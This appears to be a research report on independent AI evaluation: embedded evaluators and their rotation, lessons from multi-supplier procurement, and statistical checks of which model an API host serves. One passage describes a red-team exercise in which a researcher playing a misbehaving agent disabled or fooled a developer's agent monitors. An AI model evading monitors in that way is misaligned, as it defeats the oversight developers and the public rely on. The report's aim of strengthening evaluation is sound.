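Some regulators keep inspectors on site permanently and limit the risks with rules about individuals. According to Charnock and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, keeps examiners at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

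Nuclear inspectors have to rotate, which ends their daily contact with the same plant staff. With two inspectors at a plant, the regulator can replace one while the other still knows the site. For one year after they leave the regulator, certain senior bank examiners can't accept paid work from a bank they supervised. Senior auditors face a similar one-year bar on taking top financial jobs at a client.

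A cooling-off period doesn't interrupt an inspection or discard anyone's knowledge, but it can make recruitment harder. It also does nothing about an examiner who has simply come to like the bank's managers. Charnock and colleagues cite these rules as precedents but offer no evidence on whether the rules change what inspectors find. The rules show that a permanent presence can coexist with limits on individuals.

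However, a nuclear plant must by law admit the next inspector, whereas a replacement AI evaluator needs the developer's consent. International nuclear inspections are more similar, because a state must agree to each inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets. A developer with the same veto could use compulsory rotation to get rid of a demanding evaluator, then reject replacements until it got a more agreeable one.

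### What evaluators learned on site

In March 2026, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer, Anthropic. Several more followed that year, and the table compares the first with three of them.

| Assessment | People | Time on site | Access | Publication terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | 1 | Three weeks | Some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's own AI agents | METR needed no approval, but its report leaves out some context without marking each omission |
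| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August | 3 | Six days over three visits | Records of the Hugging Face incident, but no queries to the model involved | OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the basic scope and terms |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | 6 | Ongoing | Internal tools, on company equipment | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic can require some redactions |
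| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | 6 | Four months | Agreed models, training data, monitoring records and staff | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

At Anthropic, a METR researcher played a misbehaving AI agent. METR reported that the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for the models of the time to do what the researcher did.

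METR described one of the weaknesses as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outside team that only queried the model would probably have missed it. But the researcher needed only three weeks on site, whereas Italian audits were weaker for up to three years after a change of firm. If a capable newcomer can learn enough in weeks, rotating people should do much less harm in AI evaluation than in auditing.

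One person's success on part of one system is weak evidence for that. The researcher also benefited from METR's familiarity with Anthropic's safety work, which came from reviewing the company's risk reports. A newcomer from a different organisation would have lacked that background.

The OpenAI investigation shows more clearly what a short stay can miss. OpenAI and the investigators had planned a two-day visit at the end of July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that this visit left questions about how OpenAI had compiled the data. The team returned for two days in early August to resolve them and run more experiments, and again in mid-August for a fuller set of records.

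The investigators learned only on their third visit that they had misread a term that appeared throughout the agents' messages. They had thought it referred to a phase of a project, but it was the name of an agent that had helped to organise the others. If three new people had come on each visit, they would have had to start again with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long transcripts. They might have noticed other things, but would have been less likely to discover an error in the earlier reading.

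The investigators gained all of this knowledge by returning to the same evidence over less than three weeks, so it did not require a long relationship with OpenAI. This suggests that an evaluator should keep the same people until an investigation ends and change them afterwards.

### A relationship that new staff would inherit

METR used roughly $400,000 of free API credits in the OpenAI investigation. OpenAI limited verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

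In a footnote, METR disclosed that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. Its investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to examine future incidents, and this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, and the report is unflattering to OpenAI. But the disclosure is unusually direct evidence that an evaluator's relationship with a developer can influence a report, at least in minor ways.

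Rotating staff would not have removed that influence. Three different people from METR would have had the same reasons to preserve access for METR and for other evaluators. Similarly, when an audit firm changes the partner, it keeps the client and the fees, and therefore most of the rent that DeAngelo's theory describes.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the larger METR team and named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no fee, but it arguably depends on developers operationally because it can't do its work without their cooperation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, so METR could replace some members while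 the others stay.

### Staying, rotating or asking a colleague

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators should have a continuous presence inside developers. Developers frequently change their models, their monitoring and the permissions they give AI agents, so findings from a short visit soon go out of date. Evaluators who stay can investigate an incident at once and check months later whether a repair still works. They also don't have to arrange access and learn the systems again for each assessment.

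The paper acknowledges that working closely with a developer for a long time could threaten evaluators' independence. It suggests rotating evaluators between successive reviews so that they become less familiar with the developer, but warns that newcomers would have to learn the developer's systems and that an organisation would need enough qualified people. A continuous assessment also has no obvious point at which to change evaluators, though the detailed public reports that Charnock and colleagues want at least every quarter could provide one.

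The shortage of people is serious. If each of the six METR staff at Anthropic served for a year and then stayed away for a year, METR would need 12 people to cover that one developer. Covering three developers this way would take 36 people, roughly METR's entire staff in January 2026. Moving people directly from one developer to another would require fewer people, but it would make developers worry more that their secrets would reach competitors.

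Where rotation isn't possible, Charnock et al. propose that an embedded evaluator's findings be reviewed periodically by colleagues who don't work at the developer. This is much cheaper than rotation, and the evidence from China gives some reason to expect it to help. Partners there seem to have worked harder because a colleague was about to see their work, and embedded evaluators might do the same.

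An incoming partner takes over the whole audit and will have to defend the next set of accounts, while a reviewer from outside the team has less at stake and usually sees what the team chooses to show. EU law already requires such a review before the firm issues its report on a listed company, but lawmakers still thought partner rotation necessary.

A reviewer from the same organisation may also bring few new ideas. Federsel found that auditors emphasised nearly the same topics when only the partner changed, and a colleague who only reads the findings would probably change the emphasis even less. If Horton and colleagues are right that partner rotation works only under the threat of a rival's inspection, an internal review would be weaker still.

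For security, Charnock and colleagues recommend company-managed devices and restrictions on what evaluators take off site, which would keep much of the evidence from an off-site reviewer. A reviewer who saw only the draft could easily have missed METR's misreading of the agent's name, because the draft would have looked consistent. Reviewers should therefore be able to visit the developer, examine a sample of the original records and question its staff.

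Even that might not be enough for what evaluators learn in conversation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. A reviewer could check that Apollo had done this, but might have no other way to assess the missing information.

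Auditors can also compare a colleague's work with detailed professional standards. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra was one of the METR investigators at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity. Without such standards, it is harder for a reviewer to show that a colleague is wrong, but a second reading is more valuable because much of the evidence allows several interpretations.

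Off-site colleagues may have their own ties to the developer. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic's risk assessments and found weaknesses in its monitoring, so Gyges goes too far in concluding that it can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic at all. But METR would have to choose reviewers for their lack of ties to Anthropic, not just because they work somewhere else.

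## What has buying from several suppliers achieved in public procurement?

Public buyers have often got better products and a useful backup by splitting an order between suppliers. The effect on price is less certain, because a second supplier is expensive to set up and each firm gets less practice when they share the work. The best-documented cases are American weapons and spacecraft, which cost enough for auditors to follow them for years. They provide much less evidence about independence. In one of them, NASA wanted to keep two suppliers, and this impaired its judgement of an unreliable spacecraft.

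### The cost of dividing an order

A new supplier has to buy tools, train staff and prove that its product works, and the buyer has to manage another contract. Splitting the order also leaves each firm less efficient than a sole supplier would be, because manufacturers waste less time and material as they repeat a job.

Engineers describe this with a learning curve. On an 85% curve, the cost of a unit falls to 85% of its earlier level each time the total number produced doubles. If the first unit costs c, the nth costs:

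c × nᵇ, where b = log 0.85 ÷ log 2, or about −0.23

If the first unit costs $100, the 500th costs about $23.30 and the 1,000th about $19.80. If a buyer splits an order for 1,000 units equally between two firms, each firm stops at its 500th unit, which costs about 18% more than the 1,000th unit from a single firm (1 ÷ 0.85 = 1.18). The average cost of the whole order rises by nearly the same proportion, so competition must cut the price by 15% for the buyer to break even. A 70/30 split keeps more of the savings from learning and needs a cut of about 14%.

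Set-up costs raise the threshold further, especially for small orders. If the second supplier costs $50 million to establish, competition must cut prices by about 19% on an order that one firm could have filled for $1 billion, and by more than half on an order it could have filled for $100 million.

### What the buyer gets in return

A supplier with no competitor can exaggerate its costs, because the buyer can't see them. Anton and Yao (1987), in *Second sourcing and the experience curve*, modelled a government that first buys a new weapon from its developer, then holds an auction that lets a second firm bid for the remaining production. The government can also abandon the new weapon for a more expensive alternative. The contracts that cost the government least make the developer reveal its true costs, and they work because the government really will stop production if the developer reports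 high costs. Without that threat, a developer with low costs could claim high ones and keep the difference.

A government can't make either threat to the developer of a closed AI model, because the developer is the only source of that model and testing a different one wouldn't answer the same question.

Riordan and Sappington's *Second Sourcing* (1989) found that a buyer can often do better with one supplier. A developer invests in research partly because it hopes to profit from making the product later, and it has less reason to invest if it expects to share production with a competitor. However, *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* found that dividing orders lowers the total expected cost in some cases, even when suppliers learn by doing and pay to enter the market.

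Suppliers can also exploit a buyer's wish to keep both. *Back to the Future* (Letts, McGinn and Beutel, 2023) describes firms that realised they could bid high and still get the smaller share of a divided order. For example, if the winner supplies 600 units at $100 each and the loser supplies 400 at $130, the buyer pays an average of $112 per unit. Alcalde and Dahm propose letting the bids determine the size of each share. Their method can cost less than choosing a single winner, but only if the firms that win nothing were competitive too, which requires at least three serious bidders.

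A second supplier also makes a total loss of supply less likely, but it reduces the average loss only if the surviving supplier can expand. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the other. With one supplier, the buyer has a 10% chance of losing everything. With two that each provide half, the chance of losing everything falls to 1%, but the chance of losing half is 18%. The average loss is 10% of the supply in both cases. If the surviving supplier can replace all the missing output, the average loss drops to 1%.

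### Fighter engines

In the 1970s the US Air Force relied on Pratt & Whitney for the engine of its F-15 fighter and planned to use the same engine in the F-16. The engine wore out quickly, and according to Letts and colleagues, the Air Force and the company couldn't agree on who should pay to fix it. The Air Force therefore helped General Electric develop a competing engine.

In February 1984 the US Air Force split a single year's order for fighter engines, buying 120 from General Electric and 40 from Pratt & Whitney. *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was* (2025) reports that Pratt & Whitney nearly got nothing, because its price rose sharply for anything less than the whole order. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found in its *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984) that the split cost more than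 giving either company the whole order. GAO still considered the decision reasonable because the Air Force expected later savings, more responsive suppliers and protection against interruptions.

The Air Force redivided the order every year, so both companies had a reason to improve their offers even after winning a share. General Electric's share fell from 75% in the first year to 36% in the sixth, and the two companies' total shares were almost equal.

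Sullivan (2007), in *Defense Acquisitions*, told Congress on behalf of GAO that buying from more than one supplier had saved the Air Force nearly 30% on buying the engines and about 16% on running them over the first four years, and about 21% over the engines' whole lives. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the minimum interval between overhauls of an engine's hottest parts also rose, from 1,800 operating cycles to 4,000.

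Those savings are measured against the programme's original cost estimate, because nobody knows what Pratt & Whitney would have charged without a competitor. If that estimate was too high, the savings are overstated. The technical task was also easy. *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* (Camm and Glennan, 1993) attributes the programme's success partly to its low risk, since both companies made small changes to existing engines.

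Other engine competitions achieved less. To get a second source for General Electric's F404 engine, the Navy hired Pratt & Whitney to build it from General Electric's design. Officials told GAO that this made the suppliers somewhat more responsive but gave them no reason to compete on design. Pratt & Whitney's engines would also share any flaw in the original design.

### Missiles

The evidence on missiles is more mixed. Letts and colleagues cite research in which second sourcing reduced the lifetime cost of 14 missile programmes by 20%. But *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990) examined prices in four missile programmes and found that the government lost money on all of them. Production rates helped explain the differences between suppliers' prices, which fits the concern that splitting an order leaves each factory with too little work.

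*Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* (Lyon, 2000) may explain the disagreement. Lyon compared 14 missile systems, produced for an average of 12.5 years, after grouping them by the complexity of their guidance. A second supplier produced no apparent savings on simple missiles. For the average complex missile, it sped up learning enough to lower unit costs by the seventh year. Lyon notes that suppliers can collude more easily, even without an explicit agreement, when each can guess the other's costs, which is probably easier with simple technology. He did not settle whether the savings on complex missiles covered the cost of teaching a second firm to make them.

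Such comparisons can mislead because governments don't choose programmes for second sourcing at random. Lyon (2006), in *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?*, found that governments added a second supplier more often after the original one had quality problems. A simple comparison could therefore attribute to the second supplier costs that the first had caused. After correcting for this, Lyon found that dual sourcing significantly reduced what the government paid. This is better evidence of savings than a comparison with an old cost estimate, but it covers only one kind of product.

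The Tomahawk cruise missile had unusually favourable conditions for buying from two suppliers. Letts and colleagues report that establishing the second supplier cost less than 2% of the expected production budget, and that the missile's reliability rose from 80% to 97% while orders were split between the two suppliers each year. They also cite savings of $630 million up to 1994, but that figure was forecast around the first year of production.

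Ammunition for the A-10 attack aircraft is a cheaper and simpler example. General Electric had to hire two subcontractors to develop the rounds, and each found two sources for the main parts. The estimated development cost rose from $9.2 million to $15 million, but the price of a round was reportedly 80% below the original estimate. The Air Force bought so many rounds that a small saving on each would have covered the extra $5.8 million.

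### A second engine for the F-35

The F-35 fighter shows how a government can pay for a second supplier without getting competition. Congress called for an alternative to Pratt & Whitney's engine in the 1996 budget year, and General Electric and Rolls-Royce later developed one together. Either engine was meant to fit any F-35 without changes to the aircraft.

Sullivan estimated in 2007 that relying on Pratt & Whitney alone would cost another $53.4 billion over the life of the programme. A second engine would add $4.5 billion if the companies shared production equally, or $3.6 billion if they divided it 70/30. With an equal split, production would cost $3.0 billion (17%) more because each company would learn less from making fewer engines. This is close to the 18% rise in unit cost expected on an 85% learning curve when each company makes half as many.

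To recover the extra cost, competition had to save 12.3% with an equal split or 10.3% with a 70/30 split. These thresholds are higher than the extra cost as a share of the total (8.4% and 6.7%), mainly because the government would pay for the second engine early and collect the savings over decades.

Sullivan thought savings of that size were realistic because the F-16 competition had produced more. The Pentagon and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises it, concluded that competition would not repay the investment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program*. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, argued that little of the order would be open to competition. The Navy and Marine Corps wanted only one type of engine because ships have little room for spare parts, and most foreign customers would also choose just one.

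Congress had provided about $2.5 billion for the second engine by 2009, and GAO estimated in 2010 that continuing would require another $4.5 billion to $5.7 billion. The Pentagon cancelled the programme in April 2011, and the two companies stopped funding it themselves that December. Nobody can now tell whose forecast was right, but the government had paid for much of the development and still had only one supplier. That was worse than either finishing the second engine or never starting it.

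### NASA's two crew spacecraft

After the last Space Shuttle flight in 2011, NASA could send astronauts to the International Space Station only on Russian spacecraft. In 2014 it gave fixed-price contracts to Boeing ($4.2 billion) and SpaceX ($2.6 billion). Their combined value has since passed $8 billion, according to *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a June 2026 summary from the agency's inspector general.

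NASA's contracts with both SpaceX and Boeing did not prevent delays. A 2016 audit by NASA's inspector general found that delays had forced the agency to buy six more seats on Russian spacecraft for $490 million. SpaceX's spacecraft received its safety certification in 2020 and has completed 12 crewed missions. Boeing's Starliner will probably not be certified before 2027. In 2019 the inspector general estimated that a seat would cost $90 million with Boeing and $55 million with SpaceX, according to GeekWire's *NASA watchdog report sharpens SpaceX vs Boeing spaceship cost debate*.

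The second contract proved useful after Starliner carried two astronauts to the station in June 2024 for a planned stay of no more than two weeks. Starliner's propulsion system malfunctioned on the way. NASA brought the craft back empty in September, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX craft in March 2025. SpaceX could help because it already had a certified spacecraft of a different design in regular use.

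If NASA had awarded only one contract in 2014, it might well have chosen Boeing. Boeing had far more experience of spaceflight than SpaceX, and the inspector general found that this made NASA overconfident in the company. Hiring only SpaceX would also have avoided the need to rescue anyone from Starliner, but by hiring both companies NASA did not have to pick the right one in advance.

However, NASA then became too anxious to keep both suppliers. When it published an investigation of the flight in February 2026, its administrator, Jared Isaacman, admitted that the aim of having two suppliers had influenced engineering and operational decisions. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* lists this influence as one of three root causes, along with a flawed propulsion design and supervision so light that NASA knew too little to certify the spacecraft with confidence.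 The Space Review quotes Isaacman describing witnesses who believed that programme managers could succeed only if Starliner launched.

NASA had also failed to use its limited contractual right to examine Boeing's flight simulator data. A regulator that depended on having two AI evaluators could likewise overlook the weaker one's faults, because disqualifying it would leave only one.

### Suppliers that share a part or leave

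NASA hired three companies to carry cargo to the International Space Station so that a technical problem at one wouldn't stop deliveries. But NASA OIG's *Unlocking the Future Space Economy Through NASA’s Commercial Crew and Cargo Transportation* reports that the third company's craft has yet to fly and that both working cargo craft now launch on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. A fault that grounded the Falcon 9 would therefore stop both, and counting suppliers would not reveal that risk.

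NASA also hired two companies to make new spacesuits. One of them, Collins, left in June 2024 after receiving $37 million and delivering no hardware, according to Ex Terra JSC's *NASA OIG*. The inspector general concluded that NASA could no longer rely on competition to control the remaining company's costs.

A buyer may sometimes gain when suppliers merge. *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry* (Su, Yang and Sweeting, 2026) models the market for launching US government satellites, in which the two suppliers, Boeing and Lockheed Martin, combined their rocket businesses in 2006. The model suggests that the government benefited, because experience with either company's rockets could then improve both. SpaceX's later arrival, also in the model, brought further large gains and doubled the probability that the merged company would develop a cheaper rocket.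 These are predictions from a model, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the merger. They suggest that a new supplier with better technology can be worth more than a second supplier similar to the first.

### The 2004 influenza vaccine shortage

The United States expected about 100 million doses of influenza vaccine for the winter of 2004–05, nearly all from two manufacturers. Private clinics and public agencies both bought from them. In October 2004 British regulators suspended the licence of one manufacturer, Chiron, after finding contamination at its factory in Liverpool. The United States lost almost half its expected supply just as vaccination was due to begin.

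The other manufacturer, Aventis Pasteur, could add only a few million doses, because it grew the vaccine in chicken eggs over several months. Health officials asked most healthy adults to go without so that older people and others at high risk could have the remaining doses. Having a second supplier reduced the shortage but couldn't prevent it, though relying on Chiron alone would have left the country with almost nothing. Similarly, an AI evaluator with no spare staff could only partly replace one that withdrew.

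### Britain's divided IT contracts

British government departments used to buy most of their computing from a single large contractor. In the early 2010s several of them tried a "tower" model, which divided the work into layers, such as networks, data centres and office computers, and gave each layer to a different company. They often hired another company to make the layers work together.

In February 2015 the Government Digital Service, which set standards for government computing, told departments that the tower model did not fit government policy. It objected that departments had divided up their old contracts without first working out what services they needed, and had outsourced both the coordination of suppliers and responsibility for the result.

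The government still wanted several suppliers and didn't return to single large contractors. In 2014 it had announced a ban on most IT contracts worth more than £100 million. But it wanted departments to keep enough skilled staff to design and integrate the service themselves. The suppliers couldn't stand in for one another because each provided a different part of the service. A network company, for example, couldn't replace a failed data centre. Dividing work by layer makes the buyer less dependent on one company overall but leaves it with a single supplier for each part.

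### Results by goal

| Goal | A good result | A poor result |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Fighter engines cost about 21% less over their lives than the original estimate | Four missile programmes in the 1990 study all lost money |
| Continuity | SpaceX brought Starliner's crew home | The remaining vaccine maker could not fill the gap in 2004 |
| Quality | The Tomahawk's reliability rose from 80% to 97% | Starliner still lacks certification 12 years after the contract |
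| Bargaining power | The Air Force moved engine orders between companies each year | NASA lost its leverage over spacesuit costs when Collins left |

In the successful cases, the buyer placed large orders over many years, which repaid the set-up costs and gave both suppliers enough practice. Letts and colleagues warn that small or uncertain orders can make second sourcing wasteful. Evaluations of AI models probably fall between these extremes. Developers release models often enough for an evaluator to gain experience, but a specialised test may have only a few customers, and new models can make it obsolete in less than seven years.

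The suppliers also worked to a common specification, so the buyer could compare their products and replace one with the other. The competing fighter engines had different designs but did the same job. Two AI evaluators would similarly need to answer the same question about the same model, each using its own methods.

Finally, the buyer needed the expertise to judge and combine the products. The Air Force had years of performance data on its engines, whereas many British departments had outsourced the people who understood their systems. A regulator that received conflicting reports from two evaluators would need its own specialists to work out why.

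### Why bargaining power can harm independence

Procurement studies measure prices, delays and breakdowns. They seldom examine whether a supplier gave an honest opinion, because suppliers of engines and missiles sell products that the buyer can test. An evaluator's judgement is much harder to check.

Competition makes suppliers more responsive to the buyer. That served the public when the buyer was the Air Force, which wanted reliable engines. But if an AI developer could divide its evaluations between two firms and change their shares each year, both would have a reason to please the developer. They could face the same pressure as auditors whose client threatens to dismiss them. Multi-sourcing would be safer if a government placed the orders, or if the developer had to give each evaluator a fixed share that it couldn't reduce after an unfavourable report.

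Evaluators themselves can use the same bargaining power when they buy servers or test networks.

### The EU's 2026 procurement proposal

EU law already allows public bodies to divide a contract into lots and limit how many of them one company may win. On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the three 2014 directives on public procurement with a single regulation. The law firm Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation* reports that official evaluations found the directives had not equipped buyers to deal with current concerns about economic security.

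The proposal mainly addresses dependence on suppliers in particular sectors and from particular countries. The European Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules* describes measures to diversify supply chains and secure supplies in contracts linked to critical infrastructure. It mentions no general duty to buy from more than one company. *EU's procurement overhaul sets framework for 'European preference'* (Kroet and Pandiello, 2026) explains that public buyers could favour European suppliers in specified cases. This could reduce dependence on foreign companies but still leave a buyer with a single European supplier, or with fewer bidders than before.

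The European Commission is considering a law that could require companies in sensitive sectors to use at least three supply routes, according to Industrial News' *EU weighs rules for supplier dependence*. It would mainly target supply chains dominated by China.

The procurement proposal would have little direct effect on most AI evaluations, even if it becomes law unchanged. It governs purchases by public bodies, so it would not apply when a private developer hires its own evaluator. A national AI institute that bought computing or test environments could fall under the regulation, but the diversification measures would help only if the purchase counted as linked to critical infrastructure.

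## Can model access and test environments come from more than one source?

Evaluators can get test environments from several suppliers and rent an open-weight model from many hosts, but they can get a closed model only from its developer. Switching suppliers or hosts can change the score. In one 2026 comparison, an open-weight model scored 22% on some hosts and 37% when the testers ran it themselves. An evaluator who switches therefore needs a way to tell whether a different score comes from the model or the set-up.

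### Other routes to a closed model

If two cloud companies sell access to a closed model, an evaluator can keep working when one of them has an outage. A cloud host may also keep the evaluator's tasks away from the developer, which could otherwise train on them. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that developers' own services often guarantee less data security than other hosts do, so evaluators may avoid those services for private tests. But the developer still chooses which companies may host the model and can end the arrangement.

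Escrow would reduce that power somewhat. In ordinary software escrow, a neutral company holds a supplier's code and releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or breaks the contract. An AI developer could deposit a model's weights on similar terms, so that an evaluator could still test the model after the developer withdrew it. This would also provide what Charnock and colleagues call stable access, which means evaluators can still use the same model after newer versions replace it. Others need stable access to repeat a test, and it makes it harder for a developer to publish only its best runs. Escrow would not help with a new model the developer had not yet deposited.

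A government that held its own copy of the model could test it at any depth and at any time without showing the developer its tasks, but it would need expensive hardware. The testing company Artificial Analysis used 16 Nvidia GB200 processors to run Muse Spark Open, one of the largest open-weight models, according to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*. The government would also become every other evaluator's only alternative to the developer, so those evaluators might have to stay on good terms with the government instead.

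A legal right of access, such as the EU's under Article 92, lets regulators penalise a developer for refusing, but they still rely on the developer to hand over the right checkpoint. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) promises guidance by the end of 2026 on how European organisations can get models with advanced cyber capabilities for defensive work. The guidance should include contingency measures in case a developer or a non-EU government restricts or withdraws such a model, but it will not place new obligations on developers.

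Foreign governments matter here because most leading developers are outside the EU. If a developer's own government forbade it to give Europeans access, the threat of an EU fine might achieve little. A copy of the model already in Europe would be more useful, but the same government could have stopped the developer from depositing it there.

### How to check what a host is serving

Each host of an open-weight model offers it at an endpoint, an address to which customers' programs send queries. Two endpoints for the same model may behave differently because hosts set their own limits on answer length and sometimes make mistakes. Hosts also often save money by quantizing the model, or storing its weights with fewer digits.

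Comparing a few answers won't reveal whether an endpoint serves the same model as a trusted reference copy, because models generate text partly at random and the same model can answer a question in many ways. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for this. The evaluator sends the same prompts many times to the endpoint and the reference copy, then checks whether answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do.

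The test measures resemblance by counting the positions at which two answers match. Let R be the average number of matches between two reference answers, E the average between two answers from the endpoint, and C the average between one of each. The gap between the sources is:

R + E − 2C

Suppose the reference copy returns "the cat sat down" and "the cat lay down", while the endpoint returns "the dog sat still" and "the dog ran still". The two reference answers match on three whole words, so R is 3, and the two endpoint answers also match on three, so E is 3. The four mixed pairs have 2, 1, 1 and 1 matches, so their average, C, is 1.25. The gap, R + E − 2C, is therefore 3.5. If both sources served the same model, the gap would average zero.

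Chance can produce a gap, particularly with so few answers. To check for this, the evaluator can pool the answers, split them randomly into two groups and recalculate the gap, perhaps 1,000 times. If only ten of these splits produce a gap at least as large as the real one, there is about a 1% probability that two sources serving the same model would differ this much.

In simulations, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting changes such as quantization or a hidden watermark when it used an average of ten answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 endpoints from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each check cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints served something measurably different from Meta's published weights. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, while those of Microsoft Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI all passed. The paper discloses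 that Liang co-founded Together AI and says that none of the companies saw the results before publication.

These results are now old, and a failed test shows only that the answers differ, not that they are worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. One service's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers statistically different from the official ones. The paper also warns that passing the test does not certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the prompts the evaluator tried.

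The test might also help with closed models. An evaluator could save a large set of answers from the checkpoint it tested before release, then compare them with answers from the released product. A clear difference would give the evaluator grounds to ask the developer what had changed, but it would not reveal the cause, since a new safety filter could also alter the answers.

### Why hosts disagree

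Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, began checking other companies' endpoints after users reported strange test scores. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many of these scores came from the wrong sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words. Moonshot then tested various hosts and found widespread differences from its own service.

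Moonshot AI's first checking tool focused on tool calls, the structured requests a model makes to have another program do something, such as search a database. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* documentation, the tool sends a host the same conversations that Moonshot used and compares the host's tool calls with the official ones. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* results from November 2025 list 1,958 tool calls for the official service and 1,984 for Moonshot's faster version. The count for Fireworks, an independent host, was 1,703, or 13% fewer than the official service. An evaluator using Fireworks to test how well the model works as an agent could easily have blamed the model for the difference.

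Moonshot sells access to Kimi and competes with the hosts it checks, so it has a reason to find fault with them. It has published most of the checking code, so hosts and customers can repeat the checks. The current version has six parts and took about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight processors each, which is manageable for a company but a lot for an evaluator with a week of access.

Some faults have mundane causes, such as an outdated chat template. A chat template arranges a conversation in the format the model learned in training, and an old one can break tool calls even when the weights are correct. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from vLLM, a project that makes software for running models, advises users to choose copies of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates.

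Epoch AI tested several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, changing only the host. Every model's score varied between hosts. Some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing, and others rejected queries when they were busy. In one case, Amazon's Bedrock service did not receive the reasoning-effort setting, so low, medium and high all gave the same result. Epoch marked a question wrong if the host still returned an error after several attempts. It normally resolves such errors before publishing a score, so a careful evaluator would see smaller differences. Hosts did worst with the newest models, which evaluators most urgently want to test.

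The problem persists. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index that compares each host with a reference copy of the model, which it runs itself following the developer's instructions. The 22% and 37% scores came from its test of tool calls with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On hard reasoning questions, the GLM-5.2 hosts with the tightest limits on answer length got half the reference score or less. But most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

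Evaluators who run a model on their own computers can still get different results. The blogger Durner found that security test results for gpt-oss-20b sometimes differed by ten percentage points or more between two combinations of processor and software.

Most of these faults make a model look less capable than it is, and therefore safer in a test for dangerous capabilities. But an attacker can choose the best host or run the model properly. Testing through two hosts is a cheap way to detect a problem, but it isn't an independent check of the model, since both hosts run the same weights. When the hosts disagree, an evaluator who can afford it should run a reference copy.

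The same evidence shows that escrow would need to include more than weights. Many hosts of open-weight models got different results even though they had the weights and usually the developer's instructions. A government with a deposited copy of a closed model would also need the developer's serving software and settings, plus a set of reference answers to check that the copy works.

### What changes with the environment

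Most evaluators can build, buy or borrow an environment without asking the developer. Moving a test between environments is harder, because seemingly minor details can change the score. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test with 500 real software problems. For each problem, the model must edit the code until it passes automatic checks.

To do this, the model needs a scaffold, the software that gives it instructions and tools and lets it act step by step. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed scores on this test by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports scores ranging from roughly 55% to 72% across three scaffolds. Safety evaluators often need scores from both a standard scaffold, which makes models easier to compare, and one built for the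 particular model, which better shows the most it can do.

Developers have also changed the test itself. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure trouble. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on the full set could be from 67% to 71%, depending on the missing 23. OpenAI has also reported gains of up to 3% from using its newer API instead of the older standard one. Another developer, MiniMax, reported a gain of 23 percentage points from a similar switch on tau-bench, in which a model deals with a simulated customer.

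The wording of the instructions seems to matter less on simple tests. Four public versions of GPQA Diamond word the prompt differently and use sampling temperatures from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied both for one model, the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the test has only 198 questions, so the difference could have been chance. Epoch also found that most developers' own GPQA scores agree closely with its independent runs. But the tests most relevant to dangerous capabilities are usually long tasks for agents, where the set-up matters more.

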